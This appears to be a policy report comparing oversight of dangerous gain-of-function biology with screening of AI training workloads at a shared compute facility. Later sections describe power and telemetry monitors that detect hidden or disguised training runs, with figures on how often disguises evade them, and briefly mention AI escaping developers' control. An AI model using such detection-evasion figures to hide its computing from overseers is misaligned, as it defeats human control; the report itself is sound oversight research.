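An AI screening panel would have trouble finding experts without conflicts of interest. Many of the people who know how to train large models work for a few companies, own shares in them or hope to be hired by them. A reviewer from a competing company may also gain if an application is refused, so the rules should exclude an applicant's competitors as well as its partners. People with conflicts could still answer technical questions in writing, but without a vote.

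Reviewers' nationality can also compromise their independence. Member states will insist on a role in choosing reviewers and will probably get one. They could nominate candidates to a large pool. For each major application, the facility would draw a panel from the pool by lot, excluding citizens of the applicant's country. Reviewers should serve a single fixed term, so that they don't need to please anyone to be reappointed, and no government should be able to recall its nominee early. A panel might still include citizens of a state hostile to the applicant's country, but requiring written reasons for each vote would make it easier to spot a reviewer who always refuses one country's applications.

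The facility should pay reviewers the same amount whether they approve or refuse an application, and applicants should have no say in choosing them. The facility can charge applicants a fee if the money goes into a common fund. A bigger danger is that a powerful member cuts its contribution after a decision it dislikes. The members can reduce this risk by committing the panel's budget several years in advance.

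Naming the reviewers requires a compromise, because American officials have received threats. The facility could publish the full pool, with each person's employer and financial interests, but keep the panel for a particular case confidential until after the decision. This would let outsiders look for conflicts of interest while giving lobbyists less opportunity to identify the panel before it decides. For the most sensitive cases, the panel's names could stay confidential for longer, with an auditor checking them on the members' behalf.

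The applicant should supply the facts, and the facility's staff should write the risk assessment. This differs from the American system, but it would add little work if the staff were already checking each declaration against the job. The applicant could correct errors and add comments, but the reviewers would see who wrote what.

Governments will sometimes want to overrule the panel, and a rule against it would probably not hold in a serious disagreement. Requiring them to do it publicly would be more realistic. The members could set aside a decision by a recorded vote, and the facility would publish the vote with the panel's recommendation and the members' reasons. In the NIH case, the public learned about the shorter list from newspapers, and NIH explained it afterward on social media.

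Emergency suspensions need an end date as well. If officials suspect that a whole class of workloads is dangerous, they should be able to stop it without waiting for the panel. But the suspension could lapse after 60 days for any project that the panel has not examined individually. The members would then have to provide enough reviewers to keep a long list of projects on hold.

Appointment rules cannot stop a country from seizing machines on its territory. WHO's committee has operated for more than 25 years despite the same weakness, partly because the two host governments have rarely had a strong reason to defy it. A government that believed an AI training run would give it a decisive advantage over its rivals would have a much stronger reason. Spreading the machines across several countries would limit what any one host could seize, and staff from other member states at each site could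 at least report an attempted seizure.

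## Weighing risks against benefits

Even a panel that is independent, has enough time and sees every risky proposal must decide whether an experiment is worth its risk. American policy has given reviewers questions to consider but has not specified how much risk is acceptable.

### What reviewers have to decide

The health department (HHS) gave its P3CO panel eight criteria in *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (HHS, 2017). To recommend a project, the panel had to find that:

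1. independent experts considered the science sound;
2. the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic;
3. the potential benefits to society justified the potential risks;
4. no feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk;
5. the researcher and institution had shown that they could work safely and respond quickly to accidents;
6. the team would probably communicate its results responsibly;
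7. the type of funding allowed officials to oversee the work throughout;
8. the research was ethically justifiable.

If a project failed any of these criteria, the panel was supposed to recommend against funding it. Only the third explicitly calls for weighing risks against benefits. A reviewer can check some of the others, such as the laboratory's safety record, without forecasting. The second seems odd because it requires the pathogen to be dangerous, presumably to exclude viruses that nature is unlikely to produce. Making one of those would create a new danger without preparing anyone for a real outbreak.

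The fourth criterion depends heavily on how the researcher phrases the question. The obvious way to find out which mutations let a bird flu virus spread between ferrets is to make such a virus. But if the question is how to prepare for a bird flu pandemic, there are many safer options, including vaccines that work against every strain of flu. The Congressional Research Service describes a stricter ethical view, under which this research is acceptable only if safer methods can't achieve the same public health benefits. Under that test, a researcher can't rule out the alternatives by asking a narrow question.

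Under the 2026 policy, a researcher whose project may be DGOF or potential DGOF research first writes an initial risk-benefit analysis with the IRE. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they then write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan for the ITPRB. This order saves effort because nobody has to write the full assessment for a proposal that no agency is considering funding.

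Benefits may matter less than the names of these documents suggest, because an agency can't fund DGOF research, however useful it is. The United States Government mentions benefits only in a footnote to its definition, where it asks reviewers to weigh a contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible harm to society. The policy has no explicit test for safer alternatives, but the ITPRB could add one when it writes its review criteria.

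### The ideal calculation

An ideal reviewer would compare the project with the safest alternative that could provide some of the same benefit. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its consequences. For a biology experiment, it has two main parts:

expected harm = (chance of an accident × harm from the accident) + (chance of misuse × harm from the misuse)

The reviewer would approve the project if its extra benefit over the alternative was greater than its extra expected harm. Comparing the project with doing nothing would wrongly credit it with benefits that the alternative could provide more safely.

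The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to make a bird flu virus that spreads between mammals, so that health agencies can recognize dangerous mutations early. The work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a million deaths, so its expected benefit is 1,000 lives. Studying individual viral proteins, which can't infect anyone, has an expected benefit of 600 lives. The dangerous experiment would therefore save 400 more lives in expectation. If the virus escaped and caused a pandemic, it would kill 10 million people. The example ignores misuse to keep the arithmetic short.

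Two reviewers agree on all of this but disagree about the chance of a pandemic:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an infection gets out of the laboratory | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance that this infection starts a pandemic | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Combined chance | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected extra lives saved | 400 | 400 |
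| Verdict | Approve | Refuse |

The reviewers differ by a factor of two on one estimate and five on the other. Both are defensible, but together they produce a tenfold difference that reverses the verdict. Calculating the break-even probability, 1 in 25,000, is useful because the reviewers then need to agree only on whether the actual probability is above or below it.

A clean safety record would not settle the disagreement. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 per project, ten times Reviewer B's estimate, there would still be a 37 percent chance that 1,000 similar projects would all finish without causing a pandemic.

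Better information about the alternative might settle the disagreement. If the protein studies could save 950 of the 1,000 lives, the dangerous experiment could save only 50 more, and both reviewers would refuse it.

### The Gryphon study

The most ambitious attempt to calculate the risks and benefits came during the 2014 funding pause, when NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) divides the project into four parts, covering accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of information, and benefits.

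Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, explained its methods to the federal biosecurity advisory board in January 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) defined accident risk as the product of three quantities: the probability of an infection outside containment, the probability that the outbreak escaped local control, and the consequences of a global outbreak. Gryphon estimated the first with fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of mistakes and equipment failures that could let a virus out. It estimated the other two with simulations of how diseases spread. Where the scientific literature had gaps, the team interviewed people who worked in or near laboratories. Only the researchers could supply some details, such as how often they infected ferrets.

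This method worked fairly well for comparisons. Gryphon estimated that work with pandemic flu in a level 3 laboratory was about a tenth as likely (7 to 15 percent) to cause an infection as work with seasonal flu at level 2. It also found that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses would cause a local outbreak, and that few of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

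Gryphon could not rigorously estimate the absolute risk, which the ideal calculation requires. In a follow-up presentation that February, Casagrande (2016) attributed this to a lack of data about human error in biology laboratories. Workers wear or maintain respirators badly much more often than manufacturers produce faulty ones, but almost nobody had measured how often workers make these mistakes, so Gryphon had to borrow error rates from other industries. Much of this uncertainty cancels out when an analyst compares two experiments in similar laboratories, but it remains when the analyst estimates how likely either one is to start a pandemic.

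The results were also sensitive to assumptions. Gryphon compared the modified viruses with the riskiest known natural strain, which in January it took to be the 1918 flu. By February it had allowed for the protection that people gained from the 2009 flu pandemic, and the 1957 strain became the standard of comparison instead. The 1957 virus was only about a tenth as deadly as the 1918 virus, but in the revised model it infected more than 100 times as many people.

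Casagrande offered reviewers a five-step method for judging single experiments. They would describe the original strain, identify which of its properties the experiment could change, estimate the effect on the probability of escape, estimate the effect on the consequences, and multiply the two increases. For example, a recent seasonal flu strain altered to get past existing immunity might be two to three times as likely to escape local control and cause ten times as many deaths. The risk would then be 20 to 30 times as high.

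That figure is a reason for a laboratory to add safeguards, but it isn't enough for a funder to decide whether to pay for the experiment. If the original risk was very low, even a large increase may leave the modified virus less dangerous than a natural one kept in the same building. Casagrande thought much of the wider dispute came from disagreement about how much risk was acceptable to begin with, and wanted officials to set a maximum risk for each level of containment.

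Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes this research, complains in the essay *New USG DURC policy* that Gryphon never explained how to weigh a possible pandemic against uncertain benefits. This is true, but NIH had hired the firm to supply evidence, and the federal advisory board NSABB (2016) notes that NIH commissioned a separate ethical analysis. Wain-Hobson also predicted that researchers would satisfy the 2024 policy by copying condensed passages from Gryphon's report. The July 2026 policy has since replaced that one, but the temptation to copy remains, because researchers must still produce risk-benefit analyses and few are trained to do so.

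Few outsiders could check Gryphon's work. Klotz (2015) had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* covers only the chapter on accidents. A panel that must finish in 90 days can use a study like Gryphon's as a reference, but it can't commission a new one for every proposal.

### Disputed benefits

The evidence on benefits is weaker than the evidence on accidents. For its January 2026 audit, GAO interviewed eight experts on biosafety, biosecurity and biomedicine. Seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one called the advances incremental. Four said it had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. GAO chose the eight for their range of views, so the split doesn't show that the profession is evenly divided.

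Supporters and opponents disagree partly about what counts as a benefit. One supporter said that researchers had used such methods to grow the Covid virus quickly and test whether a vaccine worked. An opponent replied that companies develop vaccines against threats that appear in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation found in the laboratory will ever appear there. In the literature GAO reviewed, some writers similarly count any research that adds to the knowledge vaccine developers later use, while others count only research that led directly to a product. Almost any competent experiment meets the first standard, but hardly any basic research meets the second.

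Gryphon had the same difficulty. It collected the arguments for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed scientists. Gryphon then judged whether each kind of experiment offered something other methods could not, and concluded that five kinds of influenza experiment had critical benefits, including those that made the virus more virulent or transmissible. A reviewer can't subtract a 20-fold increase in risk from a "critical" benefit, because the two have no common unit.

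Proposals nevertheless tend to describe benefits more fully than risks. Applicants have thought about the benefits for months and need them to win the grant. The benefits are also easy to picture because they usually involve a named disease and a possible treatment. The risks depend on matters outside the applicant's field, and Casagrande warned that laboratory scientists may not know enough epidemiology to describe their own strains properly. Applicants can also lose the grant by being candid about risk, but they are rarely penalized for exaggerating benefits, because agencies seldom check years later whether those benefits occurred.

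A committee can also make the mistake of blocking research that would have done more good than harm. Knowledge can take decades to prove useful, and patients who never get a treatment because a panel refused an experiment will never know they missed it. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology made a similar point about the July 2026 policy, telling CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" on illness.

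The record of harm doesn't resolve the dispute. None of GAO's sources identified an outbreak that had definitively come from this research, and neither did seven of the eight experts. The eighth believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the research had caused the Covid pandemic. Institutions don't report all their accidents to the government, and no single database collects the ones they do report, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

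### Information hazards

An information hazard is the danger that someone will use published knowledge to cause harm. In 2001, researchers created a strain of mousepox that could overcome vaccines. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so an accident would have posed almost no direct danger to them. The worry was that terrorists could apply the same technique to smallpox.

To calculate that risk, a reviewer would need to know who will read the paper, whether they have the skill to use it, and whether they would have found the method anyway. The paper will also still be available after new tools make the technique easier. Failed or abandoned attempts are usually secret, so reviewers have no reliable base rate. Experts can change their minds quickly when they have so little evidence, as the federal advisory board did when it reversed its verdict on publishing the bird flu papers.

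Gryphon assessed this risk without trying to estimate a probability. It asked whether a result could help someone cause disease, whether scientists had already published a method, and who might be able to use it. It concluded that influenza research carried minimal remaining information risk, because methods for producing the dangerous traits were already public, but that coronavirus research still carried significant risk. This approach is practical, but it treats earlier publications as an argument for later ones, so a field that has already published its most dangerous methods gets an easier review than one that has held them back.

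Gryphon handled the missing probabilities better for theft and sabotage. It calculated that someone would have to covertly infect a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years for the risk to equal that of laboratory accidents. Reviewers can discuss whether such attacks are that common without inventing an exact rate. Casagrande concluded from past incidents that security deserved as much attention as safety.

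### Why reviewers modify more than they refuse

The P3CO panel reviewed four projects. Only one lost all its funding, although the panel also rejected the enhancement work in another. According to ASPR, the panel's changes to the two bird flu studies were meant to increase their benefits as well as reduce their risks. FDA officials told GAO that their agency had never turned down a pathogen project because of its risks.

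Reviewers have good reasons to ask for changes to a project rather than refuse it. A refusal implies that no safeguard would be enough, which is hard to prove when nobody can measure the risk. Other scientists have usually judged a proposal worth funding before it reaches a risk panel, so refusing it means giving up research that experts value. The process also favors approval. Committees at HHS agencies send a project back until the researcher has dealt with every concern, so a persistent applicant eventually gets an approval.

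Changing how an experiment is done can greatly reduce the danger of an accident. Gryphon found that moving work on modified seasonal flu to a level 3 laboratory might compensate for the added risk of the modified strain, mostly because workers there have extra respiratory protection. But better respirators don't reduce an information hazard, because the experiment still produces the same knowledge. To reduce that risk, reviewers have to change what the team learns or who can read the results.

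In principle, the 2026 policy sets a stricter standard for modifying research. The risk mitigation plan must ensure that no DGOF research takes place, so making the research safer is not enough if it still belongs in the barred category. ASPR goes further with the work it funds itself, rejecting any proposal that its panel finds to involve gain-of-function research. That rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't let reviewers make an exception for an unusually valuable experiment.

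### Judgment without numbers

Some researchers doubt that any risk-benefit assessment can reliably settle these questions, because the data are missing and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Others reply that engineers and regulators in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data. The P3CO criteria are a reasonable compromise because they make reviewers consider the same questions for every project. Reviewers also do not need to estimate the chance of a pandemic to show that a safer method exists or that a laboratory is badly run.

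Written judgments can also account for fairness, which the expected-harm formula leaves out. The people who might die in a pandemic didn't agree to the experiment, and most of them will never hear of it. An approach that only adds up lives would count their deaths the same as volunteers' deaths.

This approach is weak because "justified" can mean almost anything. Two panels could apply all eight criteria conscientiously and still tolerate very different levels of risk, and a reader of their decisions might not notice. Reviewers can reduce this problem if they give rough ranges and state which assumption, if wrong, would change their minds. In the flu example, Reviewer A would write that approval depends on the chance of a pandemic being below 1 in 25,000. Anyone who later learned that accidents were more common than A had assumed would then know to reopen the decision.

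### Weighing AI workloads

The search for the least dangerous method also works well for AI. An applicant who wants a model for designing one kind of drug may not need to train a general-purpose system, and may be able to leave virus genomes out of the training data. A team studying how models deceive their users could start with a small model. Applicants, like biologists, could rule out every alternative by defining their question narrowly, so the screening body should make them state the result they need as well as the model they want to build. It could also have them try a cheaper method first. A small training run may take hours or days, so testing an alternative is often much easier than in biology.

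Biologists' methods for estimating harm carry over poorly to AI. Casagrande could begin with a natural virus whose spread and death rate in people scientists had already studied. Even then, he considered it impossible to calculate from faster spread among laboratory ferrets how much faster a virus would spread in human cities. A reviewer of a large training run knows how earlier models performed, but may not know which new abilities the next one will have until after it is trained. The consequences are equally uncertain. Past pandemics give biologists a rough scale for disasters, but nothing comparable exists for an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

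Reviewers can still calculate a break-even point. If a proposed model would save an applicant $50 million compared with a safer method, and a serious misuse would cost $50 billion, the project is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of such misuse. These figures are also invented, but to work out real ones, an applicant who promises enormous benefits would have to explain how much of the benefit requires the riskier model.

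The two stages of the 2026 policy would suit AI better than they suit biology. Reviewers could make an initial analysis before training and a full assessment once there is a finished model to test, but before anyone uses it. The first approval would have to require enough security for a model more capable than the applicant predicts, because a thief could copy the model before the second review begins.

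## Conditions, monitoring and penalties after approval

Reviewers approve a plan, but the work can depart from it. A virus may grow faster than anyone predicted, or a student may take a shortcut. Approval therefore comes with duties that last as long as the project, and most of them fall on the researcher.

### Duties under the 2026 policy

The main conditions are in the risk mitigation plan. Besides changes to the experiment, the United States Government's policy lists safeguards such as strict cybersecurity, limits on who can enter the laboratory or handle its materials, and early notice to journal publishers. At least once a year, the IRE evaluates whether the researcher is following the plan and whether the plan still fits the risk. The funding agency must approve any change to the plan. The researcher must also tell the agency if the project's aims, key personnel or institutions change.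 The policy does not specify whether the annual evaluation involves visiting the laboratory or only reading a form.

Researchers have to stop work in three situations:

- If an ordinary project starts to look like potential DGOF research, the researcher should halt it, write an initial risk-benefit analysis with the IRE and inform the agency.
- If a project that the ITPRB has reviewed becomes riskier, the researcher should halt it and notify the IRE, the agency and the institution's designated contact.
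- If the work may have become DGOF research, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify all three within 24 hours.

Only the last duty has a deadline, and the policy does not specify whether the 24 hours begin when the result appears or when the researcher realizes what it means, which can be weeks later.

The penalties apply to a failure "to recognize and report" unexpected DGOF research, so a scientist who honestly misses the significance of a result could lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility. The maximum is the same for a scientist who deliberately signs a false attestation. The policy doesn't promise leniency for prompt reporting.

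These duties are too new to have a record, but older rules contained similar ones.

### EcoHealth's growth limit

When NIH let the Wuhan coronavirus experiments proceed in July 2016, it attached a condition based on an offer from the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance. If a hybrid virus grew more than ten times better than its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with that virus and send NIH the data. This was a fairly good rule because a researcher could tell from a measurement whether it applied.

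HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which sets out the health department's case against EcoHealth, acknowledges that NIH left the condition out of the 2017 renewal by mistake. NIH restored it in June 2018 with different wording. EcoHealth now had to compare each hybrid with "wild type strains" instead of its parent, and to notify NIH immediately, but the passage that HHS quotes no longer required it to stop work.

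The grant's fifth year ended in May 2019, and EcoHealth's report on that year was due in September. EcoHealth started the report in NIH's online system in July 2019 but did not submit it until August 3, 2021. NIH's rules required staff to follow up within 30 days of the deadline, but the HHS Office of Inspector General's audit *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (January 2023) found no evidence that anyone at NIH had asked for the report before July 2021.

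After reading it, NIH concluded that one experiment had exceeded the growth limit and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately. EcoHealth disputed that the experiment had exceeded the limit. Its president, Peter Daszak, also argued that the group had already described the experiment in its April 2018 annual report. NIH's experts thought the two reports probably described different experiments. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which did not judge the science, agreed with NIH that an annual report isn't immediate notice, but found that NIH had never clearly defined how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should give such notice.

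The monitoring looks weak in either account. If NIH was right, EcoHealth failed to report a worrying result for at least two years. If EcoHealth was right, NIH received the result in 2018 and missed it, and the experiment probably took place in the year the grant's written terms omitted the condition.

The original laboratory notebooks might have settled the matter. NIH requested them in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth had no copies and forwarded the requests to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which never supplied the notebooks. EcoHealth's staff had met their Wuhan colleagues in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, but the agreement between the two organizations lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth access to the institute's records.

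The dispute over the late report was much easier to resolve. EcoHealth claimed that NIH's online system had locked it out. NIH checked the system's logs and found that EcoHealth had not been locked out and had used the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. NIH could settle this because its own computers had recorded the evidence automatically, whereas the evidence about the virus was in a foreign laboratory that had stopped cooperating.

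HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024. On January 17, 2025, it barred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). The committee's Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the origin of the pandemic but largely agreed about EcoHealth's conduct. The Democrats' final report, which HHS cites, found that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored virus growth in Wuhan. NIH staff discovered the suspected breach by reading EcoHealth's own report more than two years after the end of the year it covered, and HHS suspended EcoHealth almost three years after that.

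### Texas A&M's unreported infection

In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium on the select agent list, while cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne germs. She was experienced with tuberculosis but had no specific training in *Brucella*, which can enter through the eyes, and her protective glasses did not fit tightly. According to GAO, CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and recorded 47 problems. They missed the infection because she felt well and nobody yet knew she had it.

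By April, the university knew about the infection because a state laboratory had confirmed it. Federal rules required it to tell CDC immediately, but it did not. When GAO investigators visited in November and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, officials who knew about the case did not mention it.

The Sunshine Project, Edward Hammond's watchdog group, learned of the infection by chance from documents it had obtained through public records requests. After the group demanded more records, the university notified the CDC in April 2007, 14 months after the accident and a year after the diagnosis.

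CDC sent 18 investigators that July. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) lists their findings, including unapproved experiments, three missing vials, poor records of who had entered the laboratories, and at least seven cases in which unapproved people had access to select agents. Blood tests also suggested that three other workers had been exposed to the germ that causes Q fever. University officials said they had thought they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. That might explain why they didn't report the Q fever exposures, but the *Brucella* infection was a confirmed illness. CDC officials conceded to GAO that the definition of exposure needed to be clearer.

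Once CDC knew, it moved quickly to stop the *Brucella* work in the affected laboratory in April and all of Texas A&M's work with select agents on June 30. A CDC spokesman said in CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* that the agency had never issued such a broad order.

Texas A&M agreed in February 2008 to pay a $1 million fine, the largest ever for violations involving select agents. Earlier fines had mostly been between $12,000 and $50,000, and the university had first proposed paying $10,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. The university's new president said in CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) that she had offered the larger sum so the laboratory could resume work sooner. The suspension therefore seems to have put more pressure on the university than the fine, which was less than 0.2 percent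 of its annual research spending. Hammond thought bad publicity was the biggest deterrent.

Publicity also gives institutions a reason to hide accidents. GAO reported that institutions may fear the attention of funding agencies as well, and that people usually assume an infected worker was at fault. Experts told GAO that some form of anonymity would encourage reporting. GAO cited aviation as an example, where investigators study mistakes without attributing them to individuals.

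Later penalties offered little visible reward for honesty. *Select Agents and Toxins*, a list of settlements from the HHS Office of Inspector General, includes a Wisconsin university that fully disclosed its own unauthorized experiments and paid $40,000. A South Dakota laboratory paid the same amount the next year for letting unauthorized people into areas where it stored select agents. The violations were different, so this isn't a fair comparison, but another university reading the list might well decide not to disclose its own violations.

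In both cases, the officials who could stop the work depended on the researchers to tell them what had happened in the laboratory. Sushil Sharma, a GAO official, told Congress that CDC's inspectors rely on documents and on people reporting incidents honestly, according to CIDRAP News' *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs*. The visit 13 days after the accident suggests that more inspections would help only a little. An IRE is closer to the laboratory than a federal inspector, but its annual evaluation will mostly rely on the same records.

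### What a computing operator can measure

A computing job creates records without its owner having to write them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes three increasingly detailed kinds of check. Compute accounting measures how much work the chips do. Workload classification identifies the kind of job. For example, a very large training run uses many chips at a steady high rate, with distinctive patterns of data exchange between them. Detailed verification confirms specific facts about a job, ideally without revealing the owner's code or data.

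The operator first needs to know which job is running on which machines. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) describes software that works this out by combining logs and readings from the chips, network equipment and applications. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that this becomes harder when several users share one chip. A shared facility could avoid much of the problem by giving each reviewed workload its own chips.

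Several recent experiments have tested whether usage data can also reveal the kind of job, mainly whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one (inference). Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips already report, such as power and temperature. Their 152 workloads included 59 disguised training jobs. Their method was about 98 percent accurate overall but much weaker against the most difficult disguise.

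These readings pass through software that the data center's owner controls, so an outside inspector can't fully trust them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to their software. Against the hardest disguise they tried, detection fell to about 50 percent for some models, but adding another test raised it to at least 98 percent.

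Both methods learn from examples of different kinds of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an approach closer to what a screening body needs. The software learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm when the chip did anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

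That is a large improvement on 14 months, but Kimpson used one chip and a very small model in a laboratory. At the false alarm rate in that experiment, a facility with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, and an operator could combine the readings from all the chips working on a job, but staff couldn't investigate every alert.

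The approach also depends on accurate recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left some of that work out of the recording, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which would at least alert the inspector to the mistake. But some faulty recordings made the monitor miss hidden training without warning. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with a job it should catch, although Kimpson found that this test doesn't expose every fault.

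It may also be possible to monitor a whole building from its electricity supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Runs that used the most effective disguise often escaped a five-minute check, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87 percent of them. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well in a real data center.

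Most of this research assumes that an inspector distrusts whoever runs the machines. A shared facility would have to consider that possibility because its members might suspect the host country, and external sensors would be useful in that case. Routine checks on applicants would be easier, because applicants wouldn't control the meters and the operator could usually rely on the chips' own readings.

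### Why metering seldom reveals purpose

Even perfect metering would show only how much a chip computed and sometimes what kind of job it ran, but seldom what the job was for, which matters most. If two teams fine-tuned the same model for the same number of hours, one to answer medical questions and the other to plan cyberattacks, their jobs could draw almost identical amounts of power.

The distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that models are becoming more capable by doing more computing when they answer questions, and that fine-tuning is becoming more powerful. A rule that examined training closely and let inference through would miss some of the most capable work.

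Reviewers have to look at the code, data and results to learn what the work is for. The operator could store a digital fingerprint of the approved files, a short string that changes whenever the files do, and compare it with the fingerprint of the files an applicant submits to run. A match would show that the applicant was using the approved files, but not that the reviewers had understood them. If the files were commercially sensitive, secure hardware might let the applicant prove particular facts about them without handing them over.

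### Changes that should reopen a review

Training runs change constantly. Engineers fix bugs, restart after hardware faults and adjust settings, and a panel that reviewed every change would soon have no time for new applications. A change should go back to reviewers if it could have affected their decision. The facility might use rules like these:

| Change | How the operator would notice | Response |
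|---|---|---|
| A restart, or a bug fix that doesn't affect the method | Job logs and file comparison | Staff record it and the run continues |
| More computing than the panel approved | Meter | The run pauses; staff can allow a small excess, but a large one goes to the panel |
| New training data or a new training method | File comparison | The run pauses while reviewers assess the change |
| Signs of training in a job approved only for inference | Usage and power readings | The run pauses while staff inspect the code |
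| A test score above the agreed limit, or an unexpected dangerous ability | Tests during the run | The run stops and the full panel reviews it |
| New people or organizations seeking access to the model | Access requests | They wait for approval |

The operator could enforce most of these pauses without the applicant's cooperation. The exception is a pause for an unexpected ability that the scheduled tests don't cover. The applicant's engineers will probably notice such an ability first, so the facility would still need to require the applicant to report it. The EcoHealth case suggests how to write that requirement. The approval should state which measurement counts, what to compare it with, whom to tell, how many hours the applicant has to report, and whether work must stop in the meantime. The facility's software should copy these terms into every renewal so that no one can leave them out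 by mistake.

Late reports are easier to deal with, because a computing operator could refuse to start a team's next job until its last report had arrived. NIH, by contrast, took almost two years to ask EcoHealth for its overdue report. The operator should also promise that a team that promptly reports an honest mistake will keep its access once the problem is fixed. Hiding a mistake should carry the same penalty as a false declaration.

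## Journal review and the release of results

By the time a biologist submits a paper, the risk of a laboratory accident during the research has passed. The remaining danger is that a reader will misuse the results, and journal editors are usually the last people who can reduce that danger.

### How journals screen for misuse

In early 2003, an informal group of 32 editors, most of them American, agreed on voluntary guidelines for papers that might help an attacker. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, quotes their main rule, to modify or refuse a paper when "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits." The editors also insisted that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. In the hardest cases these aims conflict, because an attacker needs the same details.

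The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) publishes 16 journals and has an unusually thorough procedure for screening manuscripts. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) report in *Biorisk Management Case Study* that software searches every manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of select agents, and that people check each one against questions about misuse. Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023) add in *The Biorisk Management Casebook* that the society asks authors to mention possible misuse in their cover letters. A flagged paper goes to the editor-in-chief, who may consult a committee that includes current and former members of the federal biosecurity advisory board, NSABB. The journal can then publish the paper as it is, ask for changes or reject it. ASM has published some flagged papers with an editorial.

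*Science* screens papers for merit before it considers their risks, so security specialists see only those it might publish. It also regards its role as more neutral, and its staff mainly check that authors have accurately described the precautions already applied to the work. This division of labor is reasonable if an earlier reviewer caught the risks, but the journal's check adds little if nobody did.

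In a 2011 survey cited by the National Academies, only 7.7 percent of the 155 journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use research. The National Academies found in 2017 that journals had no shared policy and that their editors had no systematic way to ask government experts for advice.

### Few flags and almost no refusals

Two publishers have released figures on how many papers they flagged:

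| Publisher and period | Manuscripts | Flagged or given extra review | Refused over misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, a sample from after the 2003 statement | 16,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| *Nature*, 2015–2016 | Not given | 6 | 0 |

By 2023, the American Society for Microbiology had never refused or redacted a paper because of misuse concerns. A 2012 survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries found only 11 who had any experience of biosecurity review, and none who had refused a paper on those grounds.

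At least one editor had refused manuscripts. Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, reports that she told a 2008 meeting about two of them. The first concerned hiding smallpox virus from the usual detection tests. Its author would not make satisfactory changes, and another journal later published it. The second modeled anthrax attacks.

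The National Academies concluded in 2017 that there had been few detailed reviews and that restrictions on publication were rare. Dangerous papers may be rare, or journals may fail to notice them. The figures can't separate these explanations, but they are better evidence about why papers weren't refused than about why few were flagged. Editors or their advisers took a closer look at the risks of all 37 papers in the table and, perhaps too leniently, found none too dangerous to publish.

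ASM gave extra review to about one manuscript in 5,300, while the Nature group flagged about one in 2,600, even though a publisher that specializes in microbes should presumably see a larger share of risky papers than one that covers all of biology. The two publishers probably counted different things as flags, which makes their rates hard to compare.

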